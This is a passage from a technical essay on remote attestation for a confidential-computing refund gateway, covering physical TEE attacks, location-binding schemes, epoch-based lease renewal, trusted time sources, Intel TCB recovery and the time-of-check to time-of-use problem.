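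There are good arguments for this view. The vendors' technical documents excluded physical attacks before the recent attacks appeared. A processor also has little control over what someone attaches to the board around it. Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's post, argued that protecting a whole system would require building it like a hardware security module, the sealed, tamper-resistant device that banks use to hold keys. Asad and colleagues think the recent attacks confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model.

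Schneier replies that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Chuang and colleagues argue that vendors design server TEEs for data centers with a trusted operator, but many projects adopt them precisely to avoid trusting the operator. Some of these projects had dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory work, a view that is hard to defend when the equipment costs less than 1,000 dollars. Customers have also heard stronger promises than those in the technical documents. RAND's guide, for example, repeats a vendor's claim that its enclaves are tamper-proof.

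The payment service can still lose money to an attack that the vendors call "out of scope", even though they are right that they never promised to stop it. Accepting the vendors' threat model is reasonable if a reputable cloud provider keeps the server. If the retailer keeps it, the payment service should treat attestation as protection against outside intruders and careless staff, but not against the retailer itself.

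AMD has also begun to address attacks that it considers out of scope. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an AMD bulletin from August, describes one that needs physical access and could run an attacker's code on the secure processor. AMD supplies fixes for Milan, Genoa and Turin as an extra layer of defense. A verifier can check for one of these fixes in the platform information of the attestation report.

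### Tying evidence to a place or an owner

If physical attacks are cheap, the verifier needs to know who can reach the machine. Sakurai proposes TEE Anchor, in which an organization vouches for the processors it keeps:

1. The cloud provider reads the unique identity of each processor from the manufacturer's certificate or from the evidence.
2. It signs a certificate that contains this identity and publishes it.
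3. The verifier checks the gateway's evidence as usual, then confirms that the processor identity in the evidence matches one of the provider's certificates.

If the retailer extracts a key from its second-hand server, the verifier rejects evidence forged with it, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a processor the provider has never registered. In Sakurai's tests on Intel TDX, the extra check took about 5 ms. The provider can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells or loses a machine, without waiting for the manufacturer.

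TEE Anchor assumes that nobody can physically attack the organization's own machines. Any organization can issue the certificates, so the payment service has to decide whose to accept, and certificates issued by the retailer would not protect it from the retailer. An attacker could also extract a key from a processor before the provider buys it, and the stolen key would pass the check once the machine was registered. Sakurai leaves this risk to the organization's purchasing controls and suggests resetting platform data on SGX machines before use.

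AMD and Intel have related schemes. AMD's VLEK shows which cloud provider a report came from, but only enrolled providers can use it. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign for its machines, much as TEE Anchor does, but only on SGX and TDX. Intel thus offers a countermeasure to physical attacks even though it considers them out of scope.

*Proof of Cloud*, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, uses evidence from a second chip, the cloud server's TPM. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own data centers. The gateway's boot measurements appear both in its TDX quote and in evidence that leads back to the TPM. The verifier checks that the two sets match and that the TPM's certificate came from the provider. These checks are meant to stop the retailer from combining a quote from its office server with TPM evidence from a genuine cloud server.

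The match needs detailed measurements because many machines run the same virtual firmware. TDX supplies them in its run-time registers, which SEV-SNP lacks, so Rezabek and colleagues built their prototype on TDX servers at Google. The TPM also has its own weaknesses. Sakurai cites delays of 300 to 550 ms for its evidence, which would be acceptable once per credential. If the link to the TPM fails, the payment service still has the ordinary guarantees of TDX, but it can no longer verify where the server is.

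A separate project with a similar name, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a public registry of processors and their locations. Several independent organizations run the registry, and new entries need a majority vote. Members may have to inspect a machine in person, which costs more than issuing a certificate but doesn't require trusting a single company. All these approaches reduce the number of people who could attack the server, but a dishonest technician in the approved building could still attack it.

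### Changes to memory protection

Encryption with freshness would give a different ciphertext each time the same data was written, so an observer could not recognize repeated values. Integrity protection would detect changed data, and the two together would also detect an old value restored by an attacker. Intel's earlier SGX for client computers had both protections, but Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave them up when it raised protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

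The overhead comes from the counter and checksum that the processor has to store and protect for each piece of memory. A tree of hashes like the one dm-verity uses for the gateway's read-only disk can protect these records, but memory changes constantly, and each write would require updating the tree. Intel told the researchers that no microcode update can change the encryption in existing processors. Sakurai does not think a robust hardware fix is realistic in 2026.

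AMD's boot-time alias check, which is available now and recorded in the attestation report, catches a memory module that misstates its size, as in BadRAM. Battering RAM gets past the check because its device creates the aliases after startup. The check also does not stop TEE.fail, which reads ciphertext without an alias. The payment service should require a passed check, since this puts little burden on the retailer, but should not treat it as proof that the memory is safe.

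### Evidence from two manufacturers

The payment service could also require two gateways, one on AMD and one on Intel, each with its own credential, and accept a refund only if both have approved the same request. Someone who stole the root seed of a Milan processor could then imitate the AMD gateway but would still need the Intel gateway's approval. If each platform had a 5% chance of a break in a given year and the breaks were independent, the chance of both being broken that year would be 0.25%.

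The same attacker can sometimes break both servers. Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel and AMD servers with the same kind of equipment, so a retailer that kept both machines in its office could attack both. Hosting each with a different cloud provider would be safer. Both gateways would also run the same refund program, so a bug in its source code could defeat them together. Refunds would stop whenever either server was down.

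Evidence from an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU does not give the same protection, even though it comes from two manufacturers, because an attacker who can forge the processor's evidence does not need to break the GPU. In the two-gateway arrangement, the payment service has to verify each gateway separately and must not let either one vouch for the other.

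## Repeating attestation in epochs

So far the payment service has released a credential after one successful attestation. If that credential never expired, the service would be relying on a check that became more out of date every day. Suppose the gateway attests on 1 March. By 1 June, AMD might have revoked the server's signing key, the auditor might have withdrawn the image because of a bug, and the payment service might have lowered the refund limit. The gateway could keep issuing refunds until someone at the payment service cancelled its credential. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in networks of small devices, where an attacker can attack a device after it passes attestation and before its owner uses it.

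The one-epoch credential described earlier is a lease that expires unless the gateway passes a new attestation. RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.) describes a use case that applies a similar rule to a whole computer, in which a watchdog timer forces a reboot if it stops receiving recent attestation results.

Each renewal rechecks what can change while the gateway runs, such as the firmware version, the revocation lists, the approved images and the policy. It does not repeat the launch measurement. If the gateway started at 9:00, an AMD report from 15:00 still contains the digest from 9:00 under a new signature.

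Producing evidence for every refund, much as proof-of-guardrail does for individual answers, would be too slow. Sharma puts a remote attestation at 200 milliseconds or more, but gives no measurement. At that speed, a gateway that received ten requests a second and attested them one after another would finish only five a second, and 18,000 requests would be waiting after an hour.

### Three ways to show that evidence is recent

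An old report still has a valid signature, so the verifier needs another way to tell when the gateway produced it. Birkholz and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

With timestamps, the gateway includes the time in its evidence, and the verifier compares that time with its own clock. If the verifier allows evidence to be up to 30 seconds old, it accepts evidence stamped 12:00:00 until 12:00:30. Both clocks have to be right. If the host can set the gateway's clock an hour ahead, it can obtain evidence at 12:00 that is stamped 13:00, alter the gateway, and present the evidence at 13:00 as new.

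When the verifier sends a nonce, as in the first credential release, the gateway can't produce the evidence until it receives that nonce, so only the verifier needs a clock. But every attestation then needs an extra message, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the gateway replies.

Epoch IDs are values that a distributor sends to all participants at regular intervals. The gateway includes the latest ID in its evidence, and the verifier checks that it has recently received the same ID. Many gateways can use the same ID, and each can use it more than once.

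| Method | Who needs a reliable clock? | What the verifier has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | The gateway and the verifier | Nothing |
| Nonce | The verifier | Every nonce that awaits a reply |
| Epoch ID | The distributor | The most recent IDs |

For a payment service with one gateway, a nonce is simplest. Epoch IDs become useful when the service has thousands of gateways, or when the retailer's bank wants to check the same evidence.

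### The epoch window

Messages take time to arrive, so a verifier that accepted only the newest ID would reject honest gateways whenever the epoch changed. Birkholz and colleagues therefore have the verifier keep a short list of the latest IDs, called an epoch window. The window must be longer if the network is slow or the epochs are short.

Suppose a new ID goes out every 5 seconds and reaches one distant gateway 12 seconds late. By then the verifier has received two newer IDs, so it has to accept the latest three. Each ID therefore stays valid for 15 seconds, and the verifier can accept evidence more than 5 seconds old even though the epoch lasts only 5 seconds. With a 60-second epoch, the same delay requires accepting only the current ID and the one before it.

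A network attacker who could forge epoch IDs could keep everyone in the same epoch forever, so the distributor has to sign them. Dropping an ID usually just stops the gateway from renewing. Delaying one is more dangerous, because a verifier that hasn't received the new ID will keep accepting evidence from an earlier epoch, even if someone has taken over the gateway since then. Numbering the messages exposes missing or reordered IDs but does not prevent delays.

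The payment service can avoid the delay attack by issuing the epoch IDs itself, since it then knows the current one without receiving a message. If a separate verifier appraises the evidence, its result has to include the epoch ID so that the payment service can compare it with the current one.

### The IETF's Epoch Markers draft

RFC 9334 describes epoch IDs in general terms but does not define a format for them. The IETF's attestation working group is developing one in a draft called *Epoch Markers* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026). Version 05 dates from July 2026 and expires on 4 January 2027. In the draft, a distributor called the Epoch Bell creates and signs the markers. It can send them on request, broadcast them to everyone, or deliver them to subscribers.

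| Marker | Contents | How the receiver checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Time tag | A date and time | Compares it with a trusted clock |
| Time-stamp information, in either of two encodings | A time from an existing time-stamping service | The same |
| Epoch tick | One value for many receivers | Looks for it among the recent ticks |
| Tick list | Several values, for use in order | Tracks the next unused value |
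| Counter | A number that always rises | Remembers the highest number so far |
| Epoclet | A time and a keyed checksum | Recalculates the checksum |

A tick list suits devices on slow or unreliable links because they can receive the values in advance. But a gateway with 60 ticks for the next 60 minutes could produce an hour of evidence in its first few seconds. An attacker who then took over the gateway could submit one piece of that evidence each minute. The draft warns that ticks, tick lists and counters allow this kind of hoarding, and suggests adding a nonce where each session needs its own proof.

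The epoclet is for verifiers that run on many servers. With ordinary nonces, the gateway has to return to the server that issued its nonce, or the servers have to share a list of nonces. An epoclet contains a time in whole seconds, a key number, optional padding, and a 32-byte checksum calculated with a secret key that all the servers hold, so any server can check an epoclet that another issued. It is 44 to 64 bytes long, so it fits in the report data field on both AMD and Intel.

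Even the shortest epoclet leaves only 20 bytes of the field, too few for a 32-byte hash of the refund gateway's public key. The gateway therefore has to hash the epoclet together with the key and the policy, and send the epoclet separately.

The shared key also needs protection, because a thief could use it to create an epoclet for next month, have an approved gateway attest with it today, and keep the evidence until it appeared new. Stealing the Epoch Bell's signing key would allow a similar attack on signed markers.

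### Renewing the gateway's lease

The payment service can combine epoch IDs with the credential release described earlier. In this version it acts as its own Epoch Bell and starts a new epoch every minute:

1. At 12:00:00 the payment service generates a random epoch ID, signs it together with the epoch's number, and sends it to every gateway.
2. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that the number is higher than the last one. It generates a one-use key pair, fills the report data with SHA-512(epoch ID || public key || policy hash), and requests evidence.
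3. The verifier repeats the whole appraisal with the latest revocation lists, minimum firmware versions and reference values. It also checks the epoch ID and the policy version.
4. If the evidence passes, the payment service creates a credential that expires at 12:01:10, encrypts it to the one-use key and sends it.
5. When a refund request arrives, the payment service checks the credential against its own clock. From 12:01:10 it rejects every request that uses this credential.
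6. The gateway also denies all refunds once its own timer runs out, unless it has renewed the lease.

The epoch ID replaces the nonce from the earlier procedure. Every gateway receives the same ID, but a gateway gains nothing by copying another's evidence, because only the gateway that produced the evidence can decrypt the credential.

The last ten seconds of the lease overlap with the next epoch, so the gateway can keep working while it renews. At 200 milliseconds per attempt, that is enough time for about 50 tries.

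The expiry time depends on when the payment service issued the ID, not on when the evidence arrived. Suppose instead that each lease ran for 60 seconds from the evidence's arrival. The gateway could produce evidence at 12:00:01, and an attacker who took over the gateway a second later could submit that evidence at 12:00:59 and use the new credential until 12:01:59. With a fixed expiry, submitting late only shortens the time the credential works.

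### Whose clock ends the lease

A timer inside the gateway is weaker than the payment service's check. Software can measure elapsed time with the processor's time-stamp counter (TSC), which counts clock cycles. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor controls the value that the guest reads. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, AMD, 2023) explains that a malicious hypervisor could make time appear to run backwards or too fast. If it slowed the gateway's clock to a tenth of normal speed, a 60-second timer would run for ten minutes, and the gateway would let through 6,000 requests instead of 600.

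AMD's Secure TSC feature removes this control. The VM obtains the counter's settings from the secure processor over an encrypted channel, and the hypervisor cannot change them after launch. Dadhania added Linux support for the feature in *x86/sev*. Another patch by Dadhania (2025) stops the VM if the hypervisor intercepts its reads of the counter, since the value would then be unreliable. Dadhania also proposed correcting the counter's reported frequency, which was typically wrong by about 0.2%. That error adds up to about seven seconds an hour but only 0.12 seconds in a 60-second epoch.

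The TDX module gives each domain a protected counter that starts at zero and only increases. Intel advises Linux guests to rely only on this counter. SEV-SNP guests have equivalent protection only if Secure TSC is on, so the auditor has to confirm that the gateway uses it.

These counters measure elapsed time but don't show the date. Reshetova, an Intel engineer, explains that Linux leaves the untrusted real-time clock on in TDX guests because turning it off would break dates and times for any guest without a remote time server. RFC 9334 suggests a way to connect a protected counter to real time. For example, the payment service could send a nonce at 12:00:00 and receive signed evidence at 12:00:01 with a counter reading of 5,000 seconds. It could then place a later reading of 5,600 between 12:10:00 and 12:10:01.

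The gateway cannot enforce the deadline alone, even with a perfect clock, because the host decides when the gateway runs. Suppose the gateway checks its counter one second before the lease expires and approves a refund. The host can then pause the gateway for an hour, or hold back the request after the gateway sends it, so that the request leaves long after the deadline. The payment service catches the late request because it checks the time on arrival, using a clock the host cannot control.

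The gateway should still keep a timer. If it also controls actions that never reach the payment service, such as emails to customers, nothing else can stop them when the lease expires.

### Choosing the length of an epoch

A shorter epoch limits how long the gateway can act under a superseded policy or an outdated attestation result, but it requires more attestations. The next table leaves out the ten-second overlap, which can add as many as 100 requests. Its money column assumes that the payment service has just lowered the limit from 200 dollars to 100, so each refund can exceed the new limit by up to 100 dollars.

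| Epoch | Requests in one epoch | Most money above the new limit | Share of the epoch taken by a 200 ms attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 50 | $5,000 | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 600 | $60,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | $3.6 million | 0.0056% |

These are upper bounds for a gateway that never receives the new policy. The gateway can process refunds while it waits for the verifier, so the last column does not represent a loss of speed. If attestation took a full second, it would occupy 20% of a 5-second epoch but less than 2% of a 60-second one.

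The verifier's workload depends more on epoch length. With 1,000 gateways, it would have to check 200 pieces of evidence a second if epochs last 5 seconds, about 17 a second if they last 60 seconds, and one every few seconds if they last an hour.

For the refund gateway, a one-minute epoch is a sensible choice. Shortening the epoch from an hour to a minute reduces the possible loss by more than 3.5 million dollars at almost no cost. Shortening it further to 5 seconds saves at most another 55,000 dollars, but a brief network fault could then stop refunds.

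The standards do not set a fixed epoch length. Birkholz and colleagues leave the maximum age of evidence to each verifier's policy, and the Epoch Markers draft lets each deployment set the length. Sharma proposes 60 seconds for health care.

According to Microsoft's *ADR 0009* (2025), a record of a design decision, the company's Agent Governance Toolkit for controlling AI agents supports nonces but not epochs. A program that connects to an agent can demand a fresh nonce each time or accept a stored result from an earlier check. The toolkit's evidence is a message signed with the agent's own key, so a fresh nonce shows that the holder of the key has just replied, but not which software is running.

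### The 60-second epochs in EHV

Sharma's EHV, the design that filters a model's tokens, validates a hash of the policy once per epoch. Within the epoch, each action needs only a quick comparison of the local policy's hash with the validated one. If they differ, the system attests again.

Sharma illustrates the benefit with 5,000 medical agents that each make 100 recommendations an hour, or 500,000 an hour in total. A regulator halves the maximum dose of a cancer drug. In the existing process, manual review, committee approval, changes to the records system and staff training take 14 days:

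500,000 × 24 × 14 = 168,000,000 recommendations under the old policy

With 60-second epochs, Sharma counts a maximum delay of 59 seconds:

500,000 ÷ 3,600 × 59 ≈ 8,194 recommendations

The ratio is about 20,500, a reduction of about four orders of magnitude rather than the five the paper states. The 59-second figure is also correct only if time is counted in whole seconds. An update that just misses the start of an epoch could wait almost 60 seconds, which raises the maximum to about 8,333.

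The choice of baseline matters much more. Most of the gain comes from replacing a manual process with automatic distribution, which doesn't require a TEE. A hospital whose ordinary servers fetched the latest dose limit every minute would achieve the same reduction. Attestation would not make the update faster, but it would add evidence that the servers run approved software and have loaded the new limit.

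The two calculations also start at different points. The 14 days include committee approval, but the 59 seconds begin when a signed update arrives, after someone has approved the new dose. If approval took ten of the 14 days, the agents would make 120 million recommendations before EHV had an update to distribute.

Sharma applies the sub-millisecond target mentioned earlier to the whole time between a policy decision and its enforcement. The target can't cover distribution, which takes up to a second in the same example. Elsewhere Sharma explains that it covers only the check on each token.

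EHV's expiry rule has a related weakness. The enforcement program denies every action when the time since its last attestation exceeds the length of the epoch. Measuring that time requires a clock, and a host that could slow the clock would extend the epoch. Sharma says the design no longer depends on physical clocks, but that is true only of how it orders policy updates. EHV's short-lived action credentials can fix this weakness if the service that receives them checks their expiry itself.

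### Putting a new policy into force

When the payment service lowers the limit to 100 dollars, it can send the signed policy to the gateway at once, without waiting for the next attestation. The gateway checks the signature and the version number and applies the new limit to the next refund. If this takes half a second, about five requests go through under the old limit. The next attestation then confirms to the payment service that the gateway has loaded the new version.

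The 600 requests are the worst case, in which the host blocks the update and the gateway keeps working under the old policy until its lease expires. The payment service can prevent this by cancelling the current credential as soon as it changes the policy, so that the gateway has to renew before it can issue another refund. Alternatively, it can require each request to include the policy version and reject any that still list version 7. It can trust the version number because the attested program writes it. Both methods work only if the service that receives the request knows about the policy change.

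The EHV paper gives two accounts of when a policy update takes effect. In its description of the architecture, an update that has already arrived takes effect after the current action. In its analysis of stale policies, the update waits until the next epoch, and the figure of 8,194 depends on that delay. If the first account is right, the worst case applies only when an update fails to arrive.

For urgent changes, Sharma adds an emergency signal that forces a new attestation mid-epoch and cuts the delay to less than a second. In the medical example, that would leave about 140 recommendations made under the old policy. An attacker who could send false signals could keep the system busy with attestations, so the policy authority must sign each signal. The system also accepts at most one signal per half epoch (30 seconds).

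This limit can delay the response to a real emergency. Suppose the payment service lowers the refund limit and sends a signal, then discovers five seconds later that the new policy has a mistake. A second signal would have to wait 25 seconds, during which 250 requests could arrive. If the gateway accepted copies of old signals, an attacker could also use up the allowance in advance, so every signal needs a new number. Letting signed policies take effect immediately avoids most of these problems, because a correction then needs no emergency attestation.

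### Preventing a return to an old policy

The host could restart the gateway to bring back version 7 of the policy, so the payment service compares version numbers at each attestation. Leases determine how soon that comparison happens. If the gateway keeps its credential only in memory, a restart erases it, and the gateway has to attest before it can issue another refund. The verifier then finds version 7 and refuses. If the gateway had saved the credential to disk, it could load version 7 after the restart and issue refunds for the rest of the epoch.

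Policies that expire on a date are open to another kind of rollback. Suppose the retailer and the payment service sign a policy that raises the limit to 500 dollars until 2 January. If the gateway reads the date from a clock that the host controls, the host can hold the clock at 1 January so the higher limit stays in force. Intel lists rollback prevention among the mechanisms that a host can break by changing a guest's time. The payment service should therefore end the higher limit by issuing a new version of the policy, not by relying on the gateway's clock.

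EHV orders updates with vector clocks, which count events instead of reading the time, so nobody can make an old policy look new by changing a system clock. If the retailer and the payment service can both issue policies, each policy carries two counts, one for each company's updates. A policy marked (3, 5) replaces one marked (3, 4), because neither count is lower and one is higher.

But the policies (4, 4) and (3, 5) have no order, because each company issued an update before it had seen the other's. Sharma's merging rule covers only policies that have an order. For a refund limit, the gateway could apply the lower of the two limits until the companies agree on a replacement.

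### When the gateway cannot renew

A fail-closed gateway stops issuing refunds when it cannot renew its lease, whatever the reason. An attacker can therefore cause an outage without breaking any cryptography. Sharma's examples are jamming the network and redirecting traffic meant for the attestation service. If many gateways depend on one verifier, overloading that verifier could stop refunds at every retailer that uses the payment service.

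Extending existing leases whenever the verifier is unreachable would let a retailer keep using a gateway after the auditor had withdrawn its image. The retailer could block the connection to the verifier, and the payment service could not distinguish this from a genuine fault, so the gateway could continue indefinitely.

A longer fixed overlap is safer than an open-ended one. If the old credential remained valid for 60 seconds after the start of the next epoch instead of ten, refunds could continue through a network fault of almost a minute, but the maximum number of requests under one lease would rise from 700 to 1,200. Sharma recommends several routes to the attestation service and a backup in another region, which reduce the risk of an outage without extending the lease. Each backup verifier needs the same revocation lists and policy versions as the main one. Otherwise, an attacker could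 block the main verifier to force the gateway to use an outdated backup.

The right response to an outage also depends on the action. The retailer can queue refunds and process them an hour later, which inconveniences customers but rarely harms them. Sharma argues that in safety-critical settings, such as medical monitoring, halting an agent is always better than letting it act under a policy that may be out of date. That is convincing for an agent that recommends drug doses, if a doctor can take over. It is less convincing for an agent that watches patients for signs of danger, because an attacker who blocked its attestation would leave them unmonitored. Such a system needs a simple alarm that keeps working after the lease expires.

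## Which failures re-attestation ends and which it misses

The gateway's lease runs out within about a minute of a failed attestation. But an attestation fails only if the evidence has changed or the verifier has changed what it accepts. Some failures lead to neither change, so the gateway keeps passing attestation in every epoch.

### An image with a known bug

Suppose the auditor discovers on 1 June that the gateway compares each refund with the 200-dollar limit before converting the currency, so it approves a 190-pound refund as if it were 190 dollars. The bug has been in the approved image since March. The gateway has attested every minute for three months, and the verifier correctly accepted it each time because the retailer was running the approved image. The gateway will pass again a minute after the discovery because the verifier's list still contains that image's reference value.

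Once the payment service removes every value for the old image, which in the earlier example meant twelve, every gateway running that image fails its next attestation. The service doesn't have to find those gateways or rely on the retailer to shut them down. If it missed a value, the retailer could restart the old image on the machine size that still passed. The service should also approve the corrected image before removing the old values, or refunds will stop until it does.

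### Outdated firmware on AMD

An outdated server fails re-attestation only after the payment service raises its minimum for the reported TCB. AMD's version-specific keys and its rollback floor (the committed TCB) don't make the server fail. If the provider never installs firmware version 9, the server keeps signing with its version 8 key, and those signatures remain valid, so the payment service has to raise the minimum to 9 to reject it. Asad and colleagues note that AMD's key service needs time after an update to make the new certificates available, so the payment service should check that they exist before raising the minimum.

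AMD published the minimum versions for the StackWarp flaw on 27 February 2026, 43 days after the researchers disclosed the attack. With one-minute epochs, a verifier that waited for them would have accepted an unpatched server 61,920 times in those 43 days.

### TCB recovery on Intel

Intel calls its update process TCB recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* numbers each recovery and gives two dates for it:

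| Recovery | New collateral on request ("early") | New collateral by default ("standard") |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recovery 21 covers the TDX module flaws that Google and Intel disclosed in February 2026, including the one that let a hypervisor take over a domain during migration. Intel (2026) rates its advisory on the module as high severity. The recovery works as follows:

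1. Intel releases fixed versions of the module.
2. The provider installs one. If its hypervisor supports the feature, it can replace the module while the gateway runs. Otherwise it has to restart the server. Some earlier recoveries also required new BIOS firmware from the server's manufacturer.
3. Intel publishes collateral that marks the old module as outdated. At first a verifier receives it only by asking for the "early" update or for edition 21 by number.
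4. Twelve months later, Intel sends the same collateral to every verifier that asks for "standard" or doesn't specify.
5. The verifier rejects servers that still run the old module, or allows them a grace period.

Intel strongly encourages customers to understand the effects of this choice. A verifier on the default setting can keep rating the flawed module UpToDate for a year after the disclosure, which is 525,600 one-minute epochs. The refund policy forbids migration, so the takeover would not work on the gateway, but the module's other flaws could still leak its memory.

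Intel explains that grace periods exist because a sudden change of status could cut off a large share of a service's users. The payment service can get the same benefit with less risk by requesting the early collateral and setting its own grace period. A 30-day period cuts its exposure after the disclosure from a year to a month, and the service can allow none for a flaw that threatens the gateway directly.

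If the payment service delegates verification, it has to find out which collateral the verifier requests. Google similarly says in its review of TDX that customers can delegate the check but must take responsibility for the decision.

Collateral can also be wrong. In May 2025, the early collateral for recovery 19 required a BIOS update on some platforms where new microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel blamed an oversight in Intel's services. A payment service that accepted only the best status could have stopped refunds on properly patched servers.

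Intel sometimes releases a patch before any collateral that requires it. For one flaw in Xeon 6 processors, it released microcode while its advisory still described the TCB recovery as planned. But once Intel stops servicing a processor, that processor can no longer get a positive attestation result after the next TCB recovery, according to Intel, and the provider has to move the gateway to newer hardware.

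### The exposure sum

For a flaw that the verifier can eventually reject, the exposure has three parts:

exposure ≤ time to discover the flaw + time to patch it and change the appraisal policy + one epoch

Suppose the first two parts together take 14 days, or 1,209,600 seconds. With a 60-second epoch, the total is at most 1,209,660 seconds. Halving the epoch cuts that maximum by 30 seconds, or about 0.0025%, which at ten requests a second is 300 requests out of 12.1 million. Finishing the patch one day sooner would cut it by 2,880 times as much.

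Sharma uses a narrower measure, "governance latency", which is the time from a policy decision to its enforcement. This is the right measure for a lower refund limit, because nobody has to discover anything first and the epoch can account for most of the delay. But exposure to a flaw starts as soon as an attacker can use it, which may be months before anyone decides to act. A payment service that already uses one-minute epochs should therefore put its effort into reading security bulletins and testing patches rather than shortening the epoch further.

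The sum is also correct only if the attacker loses access when the old version fails attestation. An attacker who has already taken over the gateway or stolen a key may keep access.

### A program exploited after launch

Suppose the retailer starts the gateway at 9:00, and at 10:00 an attacker sends a malformed refund request that exploits a bug in the gateway. The attacker uses the bug to write to the gateway's memory and raise the limit from 200 to 20,000.

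The next attestation still passes, because the evidence repeats the launch measurement from 9:00. Neither AMD's nor Intel's hardware hashes the gateway's memory again. A new hash would be hard to interpret anyway, because a running program constantly changes its memory and the auditor could not predict the result.

The attacker can also renew the lease by having the hijacked program request genuine attestation evidence for the attacker's public key. The payment service then encrypts the next credential to that key. Shorter epochs only make the attacker repeat this more often.

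### Time of check to time of use

This is an example of the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem, in which something changes between a check and the use of its result. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies the problem on small devices such as electricity sensors. Unlike a confidential VM, these devices measure their program memory again at each attestation. An attacker can still install malware that reports wrong readings all day, then restore the approved software just before the check. Unannounced checks don't help, because the malware can erase itself when the request arrives.

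The paper defines security against this attack as a game, and its authors believe that theirs is the first formal treatment. In outline, let M be the approved code and AR(t) the contents of the attested memory at time t. The verifier is interested in the period from t₀ to the attestation at t₁. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the evidence even though

AR(t) ≠ M at some time t between t₀ and t₁.

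A method is secure if no practical attacker has more than a negligible chance of defeating it. Repeated measurement doesn't meet this definition because malware can come and go between two measurements. Measuring more often shortens the gap but can leave a small device little time for its real work.

The proposed solution, RATA, adds a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed. Software cannot alter this record, and the attestation evidence covers it. One version works without a clock by storing the verifier's challenges. Suppose the verifier sends challenge B at 12:01 and challenge C at 12:02, and malware is present only from 12:01:20 to 12:01:50. At 12:02 the hardware stores C because the memory has changed since the last attestation. The verifier sees C in the evidence and knows that the memory changed after B.

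If nothing has changed, the device only needs to attest the record. De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* that this cut attestation time from about one second to 50 milliseconds on a chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory.

SEV-SNP and TDX evidence contains no such record. The gap is also wider on these platforms, because an attacker in the gateway's memory can stay through the next check, whereas malware on a small device has to erase itself first.

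RATA would not detect the changed refund limit either, because the limit is data and the program's code stays the same. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues describe two stronger kinds of evidence. Control-flow attestation logs the destination of every jump a program makes, so it would expose an attacker who made the gateway skip the comparison with 200. It would miss the changed limit, because the gateway would still make the comparison and follow a normal path to approval. Data-flow attestation also logs the program's inputs, so the verifier can repeat the calculation and find that the approved program could not have accepted a refund of 5,000 dollars without a signature.

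These methods were built for microcontrollers that run one simple program. A confidential VM runs a whole operating system, and logging every jump in it would add far more overhead. The gateway could more realistically log each refund request with its decision, so that an auditor can replay the decisions on a separate machine. An attacker in the gateway could falsify its log, so the auditor should compare it with the payment service's own records.

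### What run-time logs add

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) can record some of what happens after launch. An administrator has to configure it with a policy (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026, *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing*). The kernel then measures the files that the policy covers, and a virtual TPM or TDX's run-time registers can protect the measurement log as described earlier.

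Such a log supplies part of the history that the launch measurement lacks. Suppose the attacker uses the gateway's bug to download a program, starts it at 10:00:20 and deletes it at 10:00:50. If the kernel measured the file before running it, the register still contains its hash at 10:01. The verifier finds an unapproved file and does not renew the lease. In this case a shorter epoch does help, because the verifier checks the log sooner.

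But the log still misses changes made only in memory and anything a compromised kernel doesn't report. Such a kernel can also report an approved file's hash in place of a malicious file's, and the hardware or virtual TPM then signs a register that matches the false log. Requiring an entry every few seconds would not help, since the compromised kernel can supply those entries too.

A log therefore gives good evidence about events before the kernel was compromised, but none about events afterwards. Moving the measuring code into AMD's more privileged service module would protect it from the kernel, but the module would have to inspect the kernel directly instead of relying on information the kernel supplies.

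### Relaunching the gateway

If the payment service suspects that someone has exploited the gateway, it has to replace the running program:

1. The payment service cancels the current credential. If it only waited for the lease to lapse, the attacker would have up to 70 seconds more.
2. The auditor corrects the bug, and the payment service replaces the old image's reference values with the new ones.
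3. The retailer starts a new confidential VM from the corrected image.
4. The new gateway generates new keys, and the retailer has the certificate for the old TLS key revoked.
5. The verifier confirms that the evidence comes from the new VM, and the payment service releases a new credential.

The new VM starts from the measured pages, so the attacker's changes to the old VM's memory don't carry over. A relaunch is also advisable after a serious firmware flaw. If the provider replaces a flawed TDX module while the gateway runs, the hypervisor can no longer use the flaw, but the update does not undo what the hypervisor has already changed or copied.

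Proof of the relaunch matters because the old VM may still be running. Most of the evidence does not supply it:

| Item in the evidence | What it shows about a relaunch |
|---|---|
| New epoch ID or nonce | Nothing, because the old VM can use it too |
| New public key | Nothing, because the old VM can generate one |
| New report identity (AMD) | This is a different VM, but it may have started earlier |
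| Higher launch TCB (AMD) | The VM started after the firmware update, if it has not migrated |
| Measurement of a corrected image | The VM started after the auditor built that image |

A report identity that is new to the payment service does not prove that the program started recently. The host could have started two gateways in March, let an attacker exploit both, and presented the second one in June. Its report identity would be new to the payment service, even though the attacker had controlled the program for months.

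A corrected image has a new measurement that the old VM cannot produce, so a report with that measurement must come from the new VM. If the retailer relaunches an unchanged image, for example every night as a precaution, the measurement stays the same and the retailer needs another way to show that the gateway has restarted. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) states the general requirement for TEEs that the measurement be fresh as well as complete.

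The payment service could meet this requirement with a random number. At midnight it sends the number to the retailer, who adds it to the kernel command line. The launch digest covers the command line on AMD, and one of the run-time registers covers it on TDX. The verifier calculates the expected measurement, including this number. Nobody knew the number before midnight, so a VM with the right measurement must have started after that. But the verifier needs a new reference value for every launch, and an AMD Identity Block would need a new signature each time.

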